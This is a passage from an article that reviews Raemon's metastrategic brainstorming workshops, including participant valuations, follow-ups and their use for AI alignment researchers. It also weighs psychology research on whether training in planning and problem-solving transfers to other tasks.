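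Raemon admitted teaching metastrategic brainstorming poorly, and had thought of the framework meant to connect the skills only the day before the workshop. Most participants did not see how the skills fitted together. The results below are therefore about the whole workshop and provide very little evidence about the technique itself.

### What the first participants reported

Nine people came to the workshop, and two dropped out. As far as Raemon could tell, nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Two people finished without a concrete plan because they had spent much of the time thinking about how to plan. One made their original plan one step of a larger one, and another realised they badly needed a vacation. Raemon wasn't sure that a major change was a realistic goal for one workshop, since it had taken Raemon about three weeks to change plans with the same methods.

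Raemon asked participants to rate how worthwhile the workshop was compared with what they would otherwise have done, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant about the same. Eight people answered, and the average was 5.5. Six gave a score above 4 and two gave a 4.

This is a good result for a first attempt, but it doesn't show that the workshop improved anyone's planning. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows what the participants would have achieved with four free days to think about their plans. They had also chosen to pay for a planning workshop, so they were more likely than most people to value one. And Raemon asked the questions himself, just after spending four days helping them.

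Raemon also asked participants for the most they would have paid, and reported an average of about $800. The report lists only six answers, from about $300 to $1,500, which average roughly $825. In *Interested in Cognitive Bootcamp?* (2024), Raemon gives the average as $850, and a month later described asking all nine participants. The differences are small, but with so few people, one missing answer could change the average by $100 or more.

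Six months later, Raemon asked again. Three people raised their figures to $2,000, two from $400 and one from $1,500. One of them had since made an important change of plan, but thought the workshop's contribution to it could be worth anything from nothing to $10,000. Another had gained an insight that still seemed important. Two people lowered their figures, one from $300 to a gut feeling of $200 and the other from $1,500 to nothing. The latter had realised that they had been too burned out to benefit and that the workshop might have hurt them.

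For these five people, the average rose from $820 to $1,240. The follow-up is more informative than the first survey because the excitement of the workshop had worn off and people had used the time to try what they learned. But the answers also varied more, and one person's uncertainty about how much credit to give shows how rough these figures are.

### The Cognitive Bootcamp

In autumn 2024 Raemon ran more workshops under the name Cognitive Bootcamp. Participants had more freedom to choose exercises, but had to explain why Raemon's exercise mattered and why their own would be better. Earlier workshops had lost focus when people had too much freedom, but people with too little hadn't gotten what they needed. The only required skill was generating metastrategies, which everyone had to attempt at least twice. The workshops aimed to make each person just fluent enough in one new skill to start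 using it at work. Raemon also began offering coaching after the workshop.

Raemon set three conditions for attending. Participants needed enough executive function to sit down with a confusing problem and carry out their decisions. They needed control over a project, since someone who can't change direction gains little from learning when to do so. They also had to be able to notice when pushing themselves was doing harm, and Raemon asked anyone at risk of burnout not to come. These conditions probably made the workshop safer and more useful, but they mean that good results would apply only to people who were already doing fairly well. Raemon later reflected that nearly everyone was weak at executive function and that it needed a separate workshop.

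Participants in the second workshop valued it at $540 on average, or $650 if RaemonLeaves out one person who said $0 and had come for unusual reasons. The two averages imply that only about six people answered. The $540 figure is fairer, because it is too easy to find a reason to exclude someone after seeing a bad answer. Another participant was burned out, as one had been at the first workshop. Raemon had planned to charge $500 for the second workshop and $1,000 for the third, and $1,000 is almost twice the second group's average valuation.

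The most enthusiastic public account is *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, by someone who leads research at an AI safety organisation and attended a shortened, two-and-a-half-day version in October. The participant estimated the workshop's value at between $1,000 and $10,000, but already believed strongly in deliberate practice. They also suggested that Raemon could introduce the ideas more gently and demonstrate the tools on real cases.

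### After 2024

In October 2024, after four workshops, Raemon told prospective participants that the series did not yet have a strong record. Raemon gave figures for only the first two workshops and promised to give up if the training was not obviously working in about a year. One LessWrong reviewer suggested that a better test would be to compare participants, a year or two later, with people who had considered coming but didn't. The two groups would still differ in some ways, but they would have a similar interest in the training.

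Another workshop followed at the end of October. Between then and March 2025, Raemon published the two guides to thinking faster, argued in a post that deliberate practice is real, and wrote another about hiring assistants to help people think, but published no post announcing a new bootcamp. A reader who nominated *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* for LessWrong's annual review, probably around the end of 2025, was glad that Raemon had done the work but thought it had not continued. At about the same time, Raemon looked back on the "Think It Faster" exercise and wrote about what to try "if I run more workshops". Neither of them gave a reason for the pause. The workshops may have failed Raemon's test, or Raemon may have been busy with other work.

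## Use in alignment research, and whether the skill transfers

Raemon developed the training mainly for AI alignment research, which tries to make sure that AI systems do what people want. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* describes a field full of arguments and counterarguments. In 2023 its most respected researchers still disagreed about which parts of the problem would be hard, what counted as progress, and even what good thinking about it looked like. A newcomer who asked one of them for direction could easily get advice that another would reject.

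Feedback in the field is also poor. Researchers can experiment on current AI systems and get results quickly, but they disagree about how much they can learn from those results about far more powerful systems that don't exist yet. They also disagree about whether humanity will have to solve some entirely new problem on the first try, with no chance to learn from a failed attempt.

*Rationality Research Report* states the goal as more and better hours of thinking about threats to humanity's survival, including work on policy and governance as well as technical research. Raemon particularly wants more long, continuous work by individual researchers, because some problems may require one person to combine ten or more years of experience, and hiring more people would not solve those. Mentors can pass on the necessary judgement, but Raemon thinks there are too few of them, and so looked for thinking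 skills that people could learn without one.

### The MATS scholars

MATS is a programme that matches junior alignment researchers with mentors. When it came to Lighthaven in early 2024, Raemon saw a chance to try the training on its scholars. The plan was to start with an afternoon of physics puzzles, then test other exercises on volunteers and adjust them to what the scholars needed. If that went well, future scholars might attend a boot camp of one week to three months before MATS and coaching sessions during the programme.

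Raemon ran a one-day workshop and then worked individually with three scholars on the planning exercise. Raemon also tried new exercises, including one in which people had to find a bug in a small program without running it. Raemon's accounts of these sessions include no measure of whether the scholars' research improved.

In a comment on the *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report*, Raemon gives a further reason for the colleague's objection to the plan. The colleague thought MATS did not select its scholars strictly enough for teaching all of them to be promising. The colleague also thought that useful alignment research depends on the hard-to-teach habits of mind, which people seem either to have already or to lack. If so, the course would not help most scholars, and the rest would not need it.

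Many of the alternatives Raemon came up with in an hour were ways to help people already doing good research. Raemon could look for blind spots in established researchers, or find them assistants. An assistant might sit with a researcher and notice when they get distracted, or know enough to work as an apprentice. Raemon knew of one senior researcher who felt two to four times as productive with an assistant, but had also heard of failures. Weekly coaching would be cheaper, and might suit independent researchers who have no manager. Raemon also considered giving up the training to work on LessWrong or AI policy.

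Besides switching to a short workshop, Raemon started helping a senior researcher and reported some early progress. The episode is a better example of the technique than the outline for the June post, because deciding how to improve a confused research field is a confusing problem. But nobody knows how the original plan would have turned out, and Raemon spent the hour looking for alternatives only after a colleague objected.

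### Reports from real work

A research lead at the AI safety organisation Timaeus attended the October 2024 workshop and wrote *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*. A few weeks after the workshop, they guessed that metastrategic brainstorming and other forms of practice had already saved them time "measured in days". They could also imagine that mastering the lessons at the start of the year would have saved them weeks at a time, perhaps adding up to months.

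This estimate is more relevant than a puzzle score because it concerns actual safety research. But it is partly a forecast, since the participant included time they expected to save over the next few months. It also reflects the combined effect of several techniques, and the participant removed the supporting examples from the public version because they might be private.

A commenter asked how anyone knew that the training carried over to real problems, and said it would be convincing if the tools had helped people get past big problems they had been stuck on for a while. Raemon reported "basically never" feeling stuck on problems that look impossible, but added that this was weak evidence because people easily fool themselves about whether their approach is good. The technique makes this worse, since a person who can always think of something else to try will rarely feel stuck, even if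 nothing they try works.

Six months earlier, Raemon had also written down a prediction about the week before it came due. Raemon gave a 10% chance to suggesting, during that week, that a Lightcone employee make several plans and pick the best. Raemon ended up suggesting this several times that week. A written prediction is more reliable than a memory, but this one measures how often Raemon gave the advice, not whether the advice was good. Colleagues did say that Raemon's prompts helped them get unstuck at the time.

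### Whether clear feedback suits an early-stage science

The commenter who used Darwin as an example was worried about alignment in particular, which they regarded as an early-stage science without precise, agreed definitions of basic terms such as "agency" and "deception". Researchers in such a field may have to stay confused for years while struggling to explain their confusion to colleagues and funders, so they have a strong incentive to settle for a question that is easier to state. The commenter granted that Darwin did use feedback in other ways, such as predicting what rock formations would look like before he reached them, and that this may have helped him notice differences that others missed.

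Raemon replied that the post was about training, and that researchers were already drifting towards work that is easy to measure. Raemon thought many chose machine-learning projects because it was easier to show that they were doing something real, and neglected harder problems that needed solving. The alternative was to follow their curiosity for months or years and hope their judgement was good. Raemon wanted people to learn to make a vague question testable without losing what was important about it, and expected that the critic could, within a day, think of a feedback loop worth trying.

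Another commenter thought the focus on feedback was closer to what had gone wrong in alignment research than to what it lacked. They also raised a counterexample to their own view, the physicist Michael Faraday, who had excellent feedback from his experiments and was exceptionally good at choosing his next question. His case shows that one person can have both, but not that one causes the other.

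This objection applies less to metastrategic brainstorming than to the rest of Raemon's programme, because going for a walk or talking to a friend doesn't require a measurable goal. The risky step is the second, where the person writes down the goal. A researcher who doesn't yet know the right question should probably write down what confuses them instead.

### Whether puzzles only train people for puzzles

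The commenter who mentioned Faraday also observed that people who practise with quick feedback tend to use trivial problems, such as simple video games or science questions that someone has already answered. The commenter guessed that this mostly makes people better at other trivial problems, where a method for finding the answer already exists. Raemon replied that hardly anyone seemed to have practised on such problems while grading themselves mainly on whether they had invented better ways of thinking. The rarity of this approach is a good reason to try it, though it doesn't make the approach likely to work.

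One reader tried planning ahead in *Snakebird*, a puzzle game whose six bonus levels they had never beaten. The bonus levels still seemed impossible early on, but after 30 ordinary levels the reader beat them all in about three days. The reader didn't always make a full plan, and the improvement was within a single game, so the result fits the critic's theory as well as Raemon's.

Another commenter pointed out that a powerful AI system may search for any weakness in the rules its designers give it, and that puzzles involve no such opponent. They suggested exercises such as programming contests, in which people compete against solutions that others have already refined. Raemon liked the idea and thought it might be worth recruiting alignment researchers who had worked in at least two fields with this kind of pressure.

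Psychologists have studied for decades whether practicing one task helps with others. They call the benefit near transfer when the tasks are closely related and far transfer when they are very different. They usually measure it by dividing the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group. An effect of 0.2 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained person would beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 56% of the time with an effect of 0.2, and about 71% of the time with an effect of 0.8.

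Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combine 14 earlier meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 participants and training that included memory exercises, video games, music and chess. They found near transfer, but the average far-transfer effect was only 0.12. It fell to zero when they corrected for unpublished results and counted only studies whose comparison group also did a demanding activity. Newer reviews of narrower subjects are similarly discouraging. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* rejects the idea that general cognitive training improves sports performance. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions*, a review of nine studies, found that the trained abilities improved consistently, but gains in daily life or at school were mixed and often absent.

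This is a serious warning about using puzzles and games to improve people's general thinking. It is less relevant to metastrategic brainstorming, because these programmes exercised abilities such as memory and attention, whereas Raemon teaches people to do something specific when they are stuck. Raemon also doubts that ordinary intelligence tests could detect the benefit, since they allow only a couple of minutes per question, leaving no time to plan. Raemon thinks a better test would use unfamiliar problems that take a smart person at least an hour.

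Raemon commissioned niplav to review the research. *Transfer Learning in Humans* (2024) took about 20 hours and found somewhat better results for other kinds of teaching. In a 1986 experiment, 895 Venezuelan students took either a decision-making course or a different course. The decision-making course met four days a week for a year and improved scores on three general ability tests by 0.11 to 0.43. Those students had far more teaching than anyone gets in a four-day workshop, and niplav wanted to examine such old studies more closely before relying on them.

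The closest finding to Raemon's exercises is about error management training, in which teachers encourage learners to make mistakes and think about them. According to niplav, a 2008 meta-analysis of 2,183 people learning to program or use software found that this training worked better than methods that avoid errors. The effect size was 0.44 overall and 0.8 on tasks where people had to adapt what they had learned. Someone who plans a level of *Baba Is You*, fails and reflects on the failure is learning in much the same way. But the training worked only when errors were clear, and in alignment research they often aren't.

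### Teaching people to plan

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested planning more directly. In its main game, people moved a spider through a web to collect rewards, which they could pay to reveal before moving. The largest gains and losses were at the far ends of the web, so the best strategy was to look there first and plan backwards. The researchers used AI to calculate the value of looking at each reward.

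One group got feedback on how they planned. When they chose poorly where to look, the computer made them wait and showed them where they should have looked. A second group got feedback only on their moves, and a third got none. Everyone then took a test without feedback. Choosing at random would score 0 on this test, and the best known strategy would score about 100.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
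|---|---|---|---|
| The same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| A longer flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| The flight-planning game, a day after training | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Feedback on planning improved scores on the original game by 0.59 compared with no feedback, and people still did better a day later on the longer game. The road trip was a harder test of transfer, because people had to look up hotel prices under time pressure. There the effect was only 0.18 compared with no feedback, and the small advantage over feedback on moves could easily have been due to chance. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in real life, because they had asked people beforehand how the lesson might apply to a road trip. In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the strategy in situations where it wasn't especially useful.

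These experiments support Raemon's decision to grade people mainly on how they thought, since feedback on moves alone rarely helped. But they taught a single strategy that the researchers already knew was best. Metastrategic brainstorming is for situations where nobody knows the best strategy, so nobody can correct each step and Raemon's learners have to judge their own thinking.

### How much of problem-solving is specific to a field

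A commenter on *Rationality Research Report* accepted that people in many fields use similar methods, such as breaking a skill into smaller skills, but thought the similarity was shallow because such a method just produces too many options without detailed knowledge of the field. The commenter guessed that about 95% of a computer program for finding the right smaller skills would be specific to the field. They also believed that most scientists made their discoveries because they happened to be interested in the right thing, and that general principles mainly keep people from doing badly.

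Raemon replied that some skills are useful in more places than others. Algebra helps in science, engineering and business, while playing the piano mostly helps with music. Raemon expected that the habit of asking "What is my goal?" would be useful almost everywhere. Raemon agreed with the commenter about how science normally works, but doubted that it would solve the most important problems in time, and conceded that spending a month on machine learning or mathematical proofs would have been useful sooner than spending it on general thinking skills.

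Research on mathematics teaching partly supports both of them. In the talk *Learning to Think Mathematically*, Alan Schoenfeld defines problem-solving as trying to achieve something without knowing a straightforward way to do it, which is close to what Raemon means by a confusing problem. Schoenfeld filmed high school and college students in more than a hundred attempts to solve unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students quickly chose an approach and stuck with it regardless of how it was going. In one case, students who had spent 20 minutes on an approach could not explain how it would have helped.

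Metastrategic brainstorming is meant to prevent this, and a person doesn't need to know much mathematics to stop and ask whether there is another way. Choosing a good alternative is harder. Schoenfeld's talk lists knowledge of the subject among the things that decide whether people succeed, along with their strategies and how well they monitor themselves. Schoenfeld also studied the strategies recommended by the mathematician George Pólya, such as examining special cases, and found that each was a collection of many narrower strategies. Mathematicians recognised Pólya's strategies as ones they used, but teachers had largely failed to teach students to use them.

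Pólya's overall method, which resembles Raemon's steps, is to understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and look back. The experiments that niplav found on it were poor and involved only basic school mathematics. A randomised trial with 138 children seemed to show an effect size of 2.4, so large that niplav suspected a calculation error or fraud.

The 95% figure is a guess, but the commenter is probably right that general methods are little use without knowledge of the field. This is less of a problem for experienced researchers, who already have that knowledge. Raemon thinks that most senior researchers also know the general principles but don't always keep them in mind, and may spend their time on a fascinating problem instead of the hardest important one. The technique might work mainly as a reminder for them.

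### The proposed trial

In the 2023 post, Raemon proposed a way to test whether the skill transfers. A large group would work on difficult problems from several very different fields. Each problem would take between a few hours and a couple of days. Everyone would get the fields in a random order, and the programme would ideally last a few months. While working, people would predict whether their current approach would succeed, and afterwards they would look for general lessons.

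The main question is whether people do better on a problem when they get it late in the programme. Suppose half the participants start with chemistry and finish with logic puzzles, and the other half do the reverse. If the people who do chemistry last do better at it than those who did it first, something they learned from the other problems probably helped. Raemon also wanted a control group that did not take the whole programme, which matters because people improve at many things anyway, as one commenter pointed out.

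The design is good, but people who are doing badly might drop out, which would inflate the later results. Raemon might also teach to the test, and hoped that other people would write questions from fields Raemon knew nothing about. Even a successful trial would show only that people had improved at problems with known answers.

A randomised trial would also be expensive. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.5, it would need only about 64 in each. Raemon noticed that some critics ask why there has been no randomised trial, while others say one would cost too much.

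In February 2025, Raemon still considered the trial the right thing to aspire to, but thought it was more important to find ways for people to track whether the training helps in their own jobs. A trial would show what works on average for a certain kind of person, but not whether the training is worth a particular person's time, which Raemon thought most people's decisions do and should depend on.

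A person who only tracks their own work can't tell how it would have gone without the training. They could flip a coin at the start of each suitable task to decide whether to brainstorm, then record how long the task took and how well it turned out. This would take almost no effort and would test the technique on the work that matters to them. They would need many tasks to get a clear answer, though, because confusing problems vary so much in difficulty.
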